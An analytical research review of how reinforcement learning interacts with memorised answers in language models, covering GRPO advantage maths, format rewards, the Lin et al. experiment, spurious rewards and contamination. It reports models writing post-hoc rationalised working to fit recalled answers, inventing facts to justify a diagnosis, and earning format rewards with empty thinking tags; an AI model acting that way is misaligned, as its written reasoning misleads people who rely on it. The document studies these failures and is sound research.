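For any group with $k$ reasoned attempts out of $G$, the summed advantage of reasoning is

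$$\frac{k\,(G-k)\,(\hat a_r-\hat a_s)}{G\,s},$$

where $\hat a_r$ and $\hat a_s$ are the accuracies of the two methods within the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends only on which method did better. When every recalled answer is correct, reasoning can at best tie. If the six short answers were guesses and only three were right, while both reasoned attempts succeeded, the sum for reasoning would be +1.55.

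The factor $k(G-k)$ makes the signal weak when one method is rare. In a group of eight attempts, it is 16 when four use reasoning and 7 when only one does. When none do, it is zero, and the group contains no comparison between reasoning and recall. If the model reasons in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight will have no reasoned attempts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the starting model can affect RL training, including through "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which common behaviour gains an advantage from being common.

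These sums give only the direction in which the reward pushes the model, because the parameter change also depends on the gradient of each response. The KL penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model, and towards any tendency the reference model has to recall answers, even when all eight advantages are zero.

### What a format reward adds

A format reward changes the competition between recall and reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and any text between the reasoning tags earns another. In a group of eight rollouts, four immediately state the answer the model recalls, 7. Two others also recall 7, but then write working to fit it. The last two reason, and one of them gets the wrong answer.

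| Rollouts | Number | Reward for each | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent recall, correct | 4 | 1 | −3.10 |
| Recall with added working, correct | 2 | 2 | +2.58 |
| Reasoning, correct | 1 | 2 | +1.29 |
| Reasoning, wrong | 1 | 1 | −0.77 |

Silent recall becomes less common because it misses the format point. Recall with working added as a post-hoc rationalisation gains the most. Once silent recall is rare, nearly every rollout earns the format point, so the accuracy of the answer again determines whether training favours rationalised recall or reasoning. If recall is right 95% of the time and reasoning 60%, training favours rationalised recall. The quality of its working matters only if bad working leads the model away from the memorised answer.

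A format reward can also help reasoning, because a model that has to write before it answers may start to calculate in that text and use the result. But a program that checks only for tags may accept empty ones. The short GSM8K examples in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment had thinking tags with nothing between them. The reward can also reinforce rationalisation only if it already occurs in some rollouts, which is more likely if earlier training gave the model practice at justifying given answers.

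### A more pessimistic theory

The odds calculation allows a correctness reward to remove a shortcut. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that such rewards bias training towards shortcuts. Their theory describes each question by a causal feature $C$, the logical structure that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature $S$, which predicts the answer only on the training distribution. It rests on two main assumptions:

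- once $S$ is known, $C$ gives no further information about the reward on the training data, or $R \perp C \mid S$;
- the shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning.

By their first theorem, outcome-based training admits a solution in which the model's internal representation, $Z$, depends almost entirely on the shortcut, $S$. In the exact case, the conditional mutual information $I(Z; C \mid S)$ is zero, so $Z$ reveals nothing about $C$ to someone who already knows $S$.

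The theorem establishes that a shortcut solution can earn the reward, but the claim that training will produce one depends on the second assumption. Chen and colleagues define ease of learning for a network that starts from random parameters. Reinforcement learning starts from a trained model, so how often the model already uses each method and how often that method succeeds matter more.

Parity violates both assumptions, because the short answer is much harder to learn than the steps and a guess may or may not earn the reward. Memorised answers fit the theory better, since recall is already available and almost always earns the reward. But when reasoning is also perfectly accurate, Chen and colleagues expect a bias towards the easier method, while the reward in GRPO would produce no update.

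The second theorem gives a lower bound on error for a model that already relies on the shortcut. Let $\eta$ be the share of the problem space on which the shortcut works, and let $\delta$ be the smallest expected loss elsewhere. The expected loss on a broader test is then at least

$$(1-\eta)\,\delta.$$

If the shortcut works on 40% of the space and $\delta$ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.3, no matter how many more examples of the same kinds the developers add. More copies of the lettuce problem, for example, don't increase coverage for a model that recalls answers. The bound gives a minimum loss for such a model but doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning produces one.

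In a third theorem, a process reward excludes the shortcut, on the assumption that a model using it can't produce valid intermediate steps. That assumption is strong for rationalised recall, because a model that recalls 7 may also be able to write a valid derivation of it, particularly on an easy problem, and its steps would then pass a check.

Chen and colleagues tested a different shortcut, applying standard mathematical rules after the prompt has changed them. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 472 problems from the MATH test set with altered rules, and compared models trained with outcome supervision to models trained with process supervision.

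| Model and supervision | Standard rules (%) | Changed rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, process | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Models trained with outcome supervision often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one. Process supervision clearly helped, but the comparison has no figures for the models before training, so it can't show whether the outcome reward caused the weakness or left an existing one in place (strengthening or keeping, in terms of the odds calculation).

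Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may get better at memorising shortcuts, because the gap between the two tests was 29.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 35.6 for the larger one. But the larger model did better on both tests, and each model kept about 55% of its score on the standard test when the rules changed.

### Reasoning that the model rarely samples

Even if reasoning would earn more reward than recall, the model has to produce it before training can reinforce it. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how far RLVR extends the set of questions a model can answer. They sampled responses to each question from models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a question as solved if at least one response was correct. Most comparisons used thousands of responses per question, but the OLMo comparison, which covered only mathematics,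 used 256.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Solved only before | Solved only after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, one ProRL model solved 96% of the questions in a single attempt, up from 12% before reinforcement learning. With 2,048 attempts per question, both versions solved all of them. The odds calculation predicts this pattern when the model already has a successful method but rarely uses it.

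In a separate run that Wu and colleagues followed over 300 steps, the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The idea that training keeps correct samples doesn't predict such losses, because keeping them should make every correct response to a question, even a rare one, more probable relative to the wrong ones.

One possible explanation is that training on some responses affects others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for RLVR that resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type grows in proportion to its current share and its fitness. The growth term for each response includes the effects of training on other responses and questions, and the equation also has terms for sampling noise. A rare solution can therefore lose probability even if it never receives a low reward.

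Some of the lost successes may not have come from reasoning. Wu and colleagues note that many benchmarks check only the final answer, and that even rare false acceptances can matter over many attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could easily reach a correct one by luck in 8,192 attempts. On AIME 2024, an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3% before reinforcement learning.

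Luck is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. The researchers also took reasoning traces from two stronger models and measured the probability the model assigned to them before and after training. On the lost questions, that probability was lower after training in every reported comparison.

SFT was better than reinforcement learning at adding solutions to those a model can produce. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt at each, and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%. SFT can show a model a solution that the model would almost never sample. If answer-only fine-tuning has made reasoning very rare, a few worked solutions might therefore restore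 reasoning more easily than further reinforcement learning.

### Selection among traits

The competition between recall and reasoning is one case of the general question of which traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for this question called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which people have mostly argued about in words. The odds calculation is a very small example of such an analysis, with one trait (reasoning) and one pressure (correctness).

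*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is fitness. The first term is selection and the second is transmission, a change in the trait among those that carry on. Let $z$ be 1 for a reasoned response and 0 for a recalled one, and let $w$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In the memorised case above, the covariance is −0.056 and average fitness is 0.88. Selection therefore lowers the share of reasoning by 0.064, from 0.20 to 0.14, as in the first round of the table.

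A trait can covary with reward without causing it. If recalled answers tend to come with fluent working, selection can make fluent working more common even when it has no effect on the answer.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the selection term by running GRPO on GSM8K for 20 steps. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components. The experiment held each feature's score fixed for any given prompt and response, which removes the transmission term. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, though the size and path of the change varied. The result supports the general principle, but the features had no labels, so none of them can be identified as recall or reasoning.

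The missing transmission term could matter a lot for answer shortcuts. A model might at first calculate 7 by writing "8 + 6 = 14" and "14 / 2 = 7", then after many updates recall the 7 while still writing the same two lines. The text and its reward would be identical, so selection between responses would show no change. If the trait is internal, such as whether the network uses the 14 to get the 7, the transmission term would account for the entire change.

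## An experiment that fine-tunes on answers and then applies reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test so far of answer-only fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models mostly on bare answers, then ran outcome-only reinforcement learning on the same problems. They measured accuracy and the quality of the written reasoning, and looked for internal signs that the model had the answer before it reasoned.

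### Bare answers to hard problems

The experiment used two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The mathematics problems came from DeepScaleR and the medical ones from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. From each source, the researchers took about 5,000 problems that the original model seldom solved. In SFT, 20% of the problems came with a rationale and the rest with only the answer. The researchers then trained the models on the same problems with GRPO.

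Recall is easier to recognise on hard problems. A capable model can solve the lettuce problem without writing out steps, so an immediate "7" is little evidence that it memorised the answer. But if a model rarely solves an olympiad problem even with written steps, and after fine-tuning it can state the answer at once, it has probably memorised it.

Hard problems also give recall a large advantage under the reward. Suppose the model reasons in 20% of its attempts and recalls an answer in the rest, and that its reasoning is right 10% of the time and its recall 90%. Keeping only the correct samples would cut the share of reasoning from 20% to under 3% in one round. This advantage would be smaller on a dataset where the model could already solve many of the problems by reasoning.

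GRPO sampled eight rollouts per problem and used a KL penalty of only 0.001, which did little to keep the model close to its initial behavior. The published settings give equal weight to a correct answer and a correct format. The prompt specified reasoning first and the answer second, and each response began inside the reasoning section.

### Accuracy after each stage

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard reinforcement learning raised the average score in both subjects.

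| Average accuracy (%) | After SFT | After SFT and standard reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Medicine | 47.4 | 53.0 |

Training a second time on familiar problems still helped, by 3.2 points in mathematics and 5.6 in medicine. Lin and colleagues argue that the overlap severely undermines reinforcement learning, but these gains can't establish that, because reinforcement learning on fresh problems might have added much more or about the same.

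The results for Qwen3-4B don't help with this question. In their text, Lin and colleagues compare their corrective method, HIPPO, with SFT followed by standard reinforcement learning on this model, but their tables have rows only for the original model, SFT and HIPPO. Either the tables omit the standard reinforcement learning run or the SFT row is mislabeled. In the table below, the first four tests are for the version trained on mathematics and the last four are for the version trained on medicine.

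| Test | Original Qwen3-4B (%) | Row labelled SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 27.2 | 39.5 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 60.2 |
| CARP-EN (algebra) | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| TheoremQA (questions that need a theorem) | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| MedQA | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 38.1 | 46.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 50.9 | 72.6 |

Training on MedQA lowered accuracy on MedQA and the similar MedMCQA, but raised it by almost 22 points in biology. About 5,000 medical questions are unlikely to teach that much biology. The original model was probably losing points because of how it presented its answers, and training changed that presentation.

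### A starting score of 12.1%

The original models' scores suggest the same problem. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 12.1% of MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test set, before any further training. The model's developers report 77.6% on MATH-500 in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and 75.5% on MATH in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Even Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning scored 63.6% on MATH-500 when Hou and colleagues tested it.

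The gap for Qwen3-4B is smaller but still large. Lin and colleagues report 49.6% on MATH-500, while the developers report 84.8% with the model's thinking mode off and 97.0% with it on. The score in the SFT row, 60.2%, is also well below both scores the developers report for the original model.

Different prompts and sampling settings usually change a score by a few points, but here the difference for the 7B model is 65 points. The most likely cause is that the scoring program couldn't find the answer in most responses. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) explains that models can lose points on MATH-500 just by failing to put the final answer in a box. Lin and colleagues instead prompt the model to put its answer between tags, so a model that usually boxes its answers might solve a problem but score zero because it ignored the tags. Response length may also have contributed.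 The 7B model's training run cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and a similar limit during testing would end many of Qwen3-4B's longer traces before the answer.

A format failure would make later gains look like better reasoning when the model had only learned where to put its answer. Also, if the researchers used the same prompt and checker to find problems the original model seldom solved, their "hard" problems would include many that it could solve but presented wrongly. A correct answer after SFT would then be much weaker evidence of memory, because the model might already have been able to work it out.

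Formatting is less likely to explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, because SFT had already given the model practice with the expected format. It could still account for some of the later gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short runs mainly install and stabilise formatting, while longer ones can add a modest gain in reasoning. One of its tests used 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them with a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Gains of 3.2 and 5.6 points could therefore come from using existing skills more reliably, without any new reasoning or better recall.

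### The quality of the rationales

Average accuracy in medicine rose, but the written reasoning got worse. Lin and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare reasoning traces on the MedQA problems that appeared in both training stages. It rated the traces from standard reinforcement learning worse overall than those from the model after SFT alone.

The SFT model set a high standard for trace quality because fine-tuning had just trained it to reproduce the rationales in its data, and reinforcement learning then did not reward it for following them. Trace quality might have fallen in the same way on unfamiliar problems. To link the fall to recall, the researchers would need to show that it was larger on familiar problems than on comparable new ones.

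Lin and colleagues also had Gemini score traces separately for several qualities, including whether the final answer was accurate, the cited facts were true, the steps were logical, and each assertion had support. After standard reinforcement learning, Gemini's verdicts on two of these qualities agreed as follows.

| Pair of verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Final answer and facts | 0.55 |
| Final answer and logic | 0.70 |
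| Final answer and assertions | 0.75 |
| Facts and logic | 0.66 |
| Facts and assertions | 0.66 |
| Logic and assertions | 0.84 |

The agreement of 0.55 means that in 45% of traces, either the answer was right and some of the facts were wrong, or the answer was wrong and the facts were all correct. We would expect this if the answers often didn't depend on the facts in the trace. But the scoring rules also lower the agreement, because a trace that cites a true but irrelevant formula and then reaches the wrong answer still gets full marks for facts. Lin and colleagues give no matching figures for the SFT model, so we can't tell from the table what reinforcement learning changed.

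### The whooping-cough answer

In the whooping-cough trace, the model misidentified the bacterium as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* but then chose the right medium, Regan-Lowe. The clues in the question, including a gram-negative coccobacillus (a short, rounded rod) and a toxin that disables an inhibitory signalling molecule, point to *Bordetella pertussis*.

To fit the clues to its mistake, the model wrote that *Pseudomonas* exotoxin A disables the signalling molecule, though the toxin stops cells from making proteins. It also wrote that Regan-Lowe medium contains iron and cysteine, which the question lists in the option for a different medium.

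Someone who believed the diagnosis would have no good reason to choose Regan-Lowe, so the answer probably didn't come from the stated reasoning. This doesn't show that the model memorised the answer, because the question was in the validation set.

Lin and colleagues present a trace from HIPPO as the faithful alternative, but it also contains false facts. In it, the model correctly identifies *Bordetella pertussis*, but wrongly treats pertussis toxin and pertactin as the same protein and wrongly adds bile salts and crystal violet to the recipe for Regan-Lowe medium. These errors may just reflect gaps in a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of microbiology. False facts in a trace are therefore weak evidence of rationalisation unless, as with *Pseudomonas*, they contradict the answer they are supposed to support.

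### Looking for the answer in earlier layers

Because a sound trace can also be a rationalisation, Lin and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model. Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this final conversion to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

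$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each token. If "7" already has a high probability in an early layer, before the model has written "8 + 6", the answer may be available before the reasoning.

The researchers applied the lens at every layer and throughout each response. After reinforcement learning, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply in very shallow layers and stayed high for the whole response. They conclude that the model first retrieves the answer and then anchors its output to that answer.

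One would expect this pattern from recall, and a few layers could hardly have calculated the answer to a truly hard problem. But the lens is least reliable in early layers, which may encode information in a different form from the last layer. The training could also have made some tokens more probable in general, such as digits or the letters of multiple-choice options. To rule that out, one would compare the correct answer with plausible wrong ones. If both "7" and "8" become more probable on the lettuce problem, the model may only be predicting some number.

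A comparison with other models would also help. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) includes one in a logit-lens study of memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math, where the answer appears in the middle layers, fades, and returns strongly at layer 23. In two control models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the answer's probability stays negligible until the last few layers, whether the output is right or wrong. The lens therefore does not find early answers in every model. Lin and colleagues would still need to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems in the same model.

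Even a correct answer in an early layer might have no effect on the output. A model could hold a memorised 7 and still calculate the 7 it writes. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the early signal and checking whether the answer changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses this approach for a different question. It removes a small set of internal features related to arithmetic and finds that accuracy in mathematics drops substantially.

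### Answer first or reasoning first

The other internal test measures how well the model predicts the same text in two orders. It uses description length, $K$, which is the negative log-probability of a piece of text and is large when the text surprises the model. For a question $x$, a reasoning trace $R$ and an answer $A$, the gap is

$$\hat\Delta = \big[K(A\mid x)+K(R\mid A,x)\big]-\big[K(R\mid x)+K(A\mid R,x)\big].$$

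The first bracket is the description length when the answer comes before the reasoning, and the second is the description length in the normal order. Lin and colleagues rely on a principle from causality research that a description is shortest when it follows the direction of cause and effect. They take a positive gap to mean that the reasoning leads to the answer, and a negative gap to mean the reverse. They sampled responses and averaged the gap over the correct ones.

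| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500: answer first | Reasoning first | Gap | DeepScaleR: answer first | Reasoning first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.22 | 49.50 | 13.72 | 71.42 | 56.58 | 14.84 |
| After SFT | 96.80 | 89.88 | 6.92 | 104.86 | 98.78 | 6.08 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.45 | 86.17 | 4.28 | 90.85 | 89.92 | 0.93 |

DeepScaleR is the overlapping set, and MATH-500 is the clean one. During reinforcement learning, the gap fell from 6.08 to 0.93 on DeepScaleR and from 6.92 to 4.28 on MATH-500. Lin and colleagues infer that the model still solves about half of the overlapping problems by reasoning and recalls the answers to the rest.

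Most of the fall in the gap came during SFT, which reduced it by 8.76 on DeepScaleR, compared with 5.15 for reinforcement learning. SFT also reduced the gap by 6.80 on MATH-500, whose problems weren't part of this training. This narrowing is expected, because SFT on bare answers makes a model better at stating answers without working. The traces changed as well, since the cost of the normal order rose from 49.50 to 89.88 on MATH-500. The averages may also cover different problems, because each stage was measured on its own correct responses.

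### What a small gap can show

If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, the gap would always be zero, because by the chain rule both brackets would equal the total loss on the reasoning and the answer. A gap appears only because a network that has to answer immediately can't consider all the reasoning it might have written. Its size reflects how much worse the model does when it answers first, so the causal principle isn't needed to explain it.

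A short derivation makes this more precise. Let $c$ be the probability that the model is correct on a question after reasoning, and let $d$ be the probability it gives to a correct answer stated at once. If the same distribution generates and scores the responses, the average gap over correct responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta \mid \text{correct}] \;\ge\; \log\frac{c}{d}.$$

The bound holds because a KL divergence is never negative. If a model solves the lettuce problem 90% of the time by reasoning but assigns 7 a probability of only 10% when it answers at once, the gap must average at least $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A gap of zero is possible only if answering at once is at least as accurate as reasoning first.

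Lin and colleagues' average gap of 0.93 on the overlapping problems therefore means that $d$ is at least 39% of $c$, taking a geometric average over the correct responses. The trained model kept a substantial part of its accuracy on these problems when it answered at once, but it may still have been much less reliable than when it reasoned first. For MATH-500, with a gap of 4.28, the same bound is only 1.4%, which is too low to show whether the model kept much of its accuracy.

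A small gap can still have causes other than recall. The next table gives three invented cases for the lettuce problem.

| Case | Answer at once | Working after the answer | Working first | Answer after the working | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the working | 2.30 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| The model has memorised 7 | 0.01 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The model is right one time in ten either way | 2.30 | 9.70 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

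In the last case, the model hasn't memorised anything and is as bad at reasoning through the problem as at guessing the answer. Keeping only correct responses hides its failures. This could easily happen with problems chosen because the model seldom solved them. The difficulty of stating the answer at once, $K(A\mid x)$, would distinguish the last two cases, but the published table gives only the totals.

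The estimate that half the problems involve recall doesn't follow from the average either. A mean of 0.93 could come from a gap of 0.93 on every problem, or from gaps of zero on 80% of them and 4.65 on the rest. The researchers calculated the gap for each response before averaging, so the distribution would be more informative than the mean. Even the distribution couldn't reveal a large group of clearly negative gaps, because $d$ can't exceed 1, so the average gap on a question the model solves half the time can't be below about −0.69.

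The gap could also have fallen during reinforcement learning without any increase in recall. After SFT, the model may already have been able to recall the answers while still producing very different explanations depending on whether the answer came first. Reinforcement learning could then have reduced the gap by making those explanations more alike.

### Familiar problems without an unfamiliar comparison

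For the internal tests, Lin and colleagues compared the original model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems used for SFT. None of these models had reinforcement learning on problems left out of SFT. Without such a model, it's hard to separate the effect of reusing the SFT problems from the general effects of reinforcement learning, such as more uniform responses.

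The contrast between DeepScaleR and MATH-500 is a partial substitute. During reinforcement learning, the gap fell by 2.51 more on DeepScaleR than on MATH-500, as it should if the overlap matters. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists MATH-500 among the benchmarks that contaminated the Qwen2.5 series, so it isn't a clean set for this model family. Contamination alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because if the model had also memorised answers to MATH-500, the two sets should look more alike, and the contrast would understate the effect of overlap.

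The difference in difficulty is a more serious problem. DeepScaleR draws on competition and olympiad problems, and the researchers chose the ones that the original model seldom solved. MATH-500 had no such filter and is generally easier. If reasoning helps less on harder problems, the gap on the DeepScaleR set can be smaller even if the model recalls no answers.

A fairer comparison would divide the 5,000 DeepScaleR problems at random, fine-tune on one half, and then run reinforcement learning separately on each half. Both runs would start from the same fine-tuned model and use problems of the same kind and difficulty, so they would differ only in whether their problems overlapped with the fine-tuning set. If the answers appeared just as early and the explanations got just as bad after training on the half not used for fine-tuning, the overlap couldn't be the cause.

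## Reinforcement learning on problems memorised in earlier training

Lin and colleagues themselves taught their models the answers. Far more experiments deal with answers that a model may have memorised earlier, usually in pretraining. These experiments cover more models and tasks, but they are less direct evidence about answer-only fine-tuning, because the model may have memorised full solutions as well as answers, and outside researchers usually can't tell how often a problem appeared in the training data, or whether it appeared at all. The memorised problems are also mostly test questions, while reinforcement learning runs on other problems. The reward can therefore affect the memorised answers mostly through changes in the model's general behaviour, whereas in Lin and colleagues' experiment it acted on them directly.

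### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some of the best-known hints of memorisation come from training runs with a useless reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, on the DeepScaleR problems. They varied the reward rule and compared the results on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Responses that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
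|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that agree with the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Those that give a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| About half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Those with anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the third rule, the researchers kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

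The odds calculation doesn't predict that random rewards will help, because recall and reasoning each earn the reward half the time, so training should not favour either one. A reward for wrong answers should do harm. Since these rewards contained almost no information about how to solve a problem, the model must already have been able to answer many more questions than its starting score suggests, though it may have either had the skill to solve them or remembered the answers.

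Results on newer questions suggest that memorisation contributed to the gains from random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though, so these figures are noisy.

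Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on a skill the model already had, writing code. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in about 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. The share with code rose to around 90% or higher under every spurious reward. When they made code more common by other means, such as a different prompt, accuracy also rose.

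But writing code more often can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a model that wrote code every time would have scored 60.9%, 11.5 points above the start. Random rewards added almost twice that. The model must also have become more accurate with code, without it, or both, perhaps because it made fewer formatting mistakes.

Under the same spurious rewards, models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly did not improve or got worse. Either explanation could account for this, since those models might lack the skill or the memorised problems.

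### Completing a question from its first words

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests whether a model has memorised a question by giving the model the first part and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. The next table shows how often two models did so when given the first 60% of the question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
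| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When given incomplete MATH-500 questions, the Qwen model completed over half of them with the exact original wording, which it is very unlikely to have guessed. It answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

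One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given the first 40% of the question, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest, followed by a derivation and the correct answer, 7. This is good evidence that the model remembered the question, but weaker evidence that it remembered the answer, because it could have solved the problem after reconstructing it. The answer figures in the partial-prompt test have the same weakness.

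*Reasoning or Memorization?* also notes that the Qwen responses often contained coherent working and even valid Python. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data included the benchmark problems with detailed solutions. If so, the model has memorised whole solutions, and a reward that leads it to reproduce them could produce sound written reasoning. Answer-only fine-tuning gives the model no written solutions to memorise.

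### Newly generated arithmetic

If spurious rewards work by making the model recall memorised solutions, they should fail on unpublished problems. To test this, the researchers wrote a program to generate RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps, and separately on 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each for testing.

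Many of the answers are long decimals, so a reward of 0 or 1 would almost always have been 0. The researchers replaced it with a score for closeness. For a response $a$ and a true value $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 7 and the model answers 8, it earns about 0.43.

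With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 samples from the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small, unsteady gains, which tended to disappear on the longer problems. A reward that favoured wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's accuracy. Only the correct reward reliably improved the model, though it was a graded reward rather than the usual check for an exact match.

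The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical skill, explains the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. If skill explained the gains, we would expect spurious rewards to help only on problems the model can already solve fairly often, which are unlikely to include ten-step expressions with long decimal answers. A better test would use unpublished problems that the model already solves in many of its attempts.

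### Clipping and likely words

Neither explanation says how a random reward could bring anything out. The leading proposal, from Shao and colleagues, concerns the clipping in GRPO.

During an update, a token's probability drifts from its value under the model that sampled it. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on the probability cancel on average while the ratio of new to old probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2, a common clipping range. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below 0.8 it does the reverse. Both effects return the probability to roughly its old value.

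For a very likely token, only the lower limit can take effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The lower limit still applies, so on balance the token becomes more likely. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so it doesn't get this upward push. Training therefore raises the probability of text that the model was already likely to produce.

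*Reasoning or Memorization?* applies this argument to memorised answers, and Shao and colleagues apply it to code. The mechanism, if real, would strengthen either memorised answers or code, so it can't be used to tell which produced the gains.

Clipping may not be the cause of the improvement under random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. The model often improved without clipping, and it got worse in some runs with clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less persuasive than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out over many samples, while even a small bias from clipping accumulates.

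### Tracing the memory through the layers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, whose logit-lens results appeared in the last section, looks for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before that training and right afterwards. This definition is loose, because a model that had only learned to format its answers would show the same change.

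They began with perplexity, a measure of how much a piece of text surprises the model. For an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens after a question $X$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\Big).$$

The perplexity of a single-token answer is one divided by the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability of the answer 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its perplexity falls from 10 to 2. A lower perplexity means the model is more likely to state the answer immediately.

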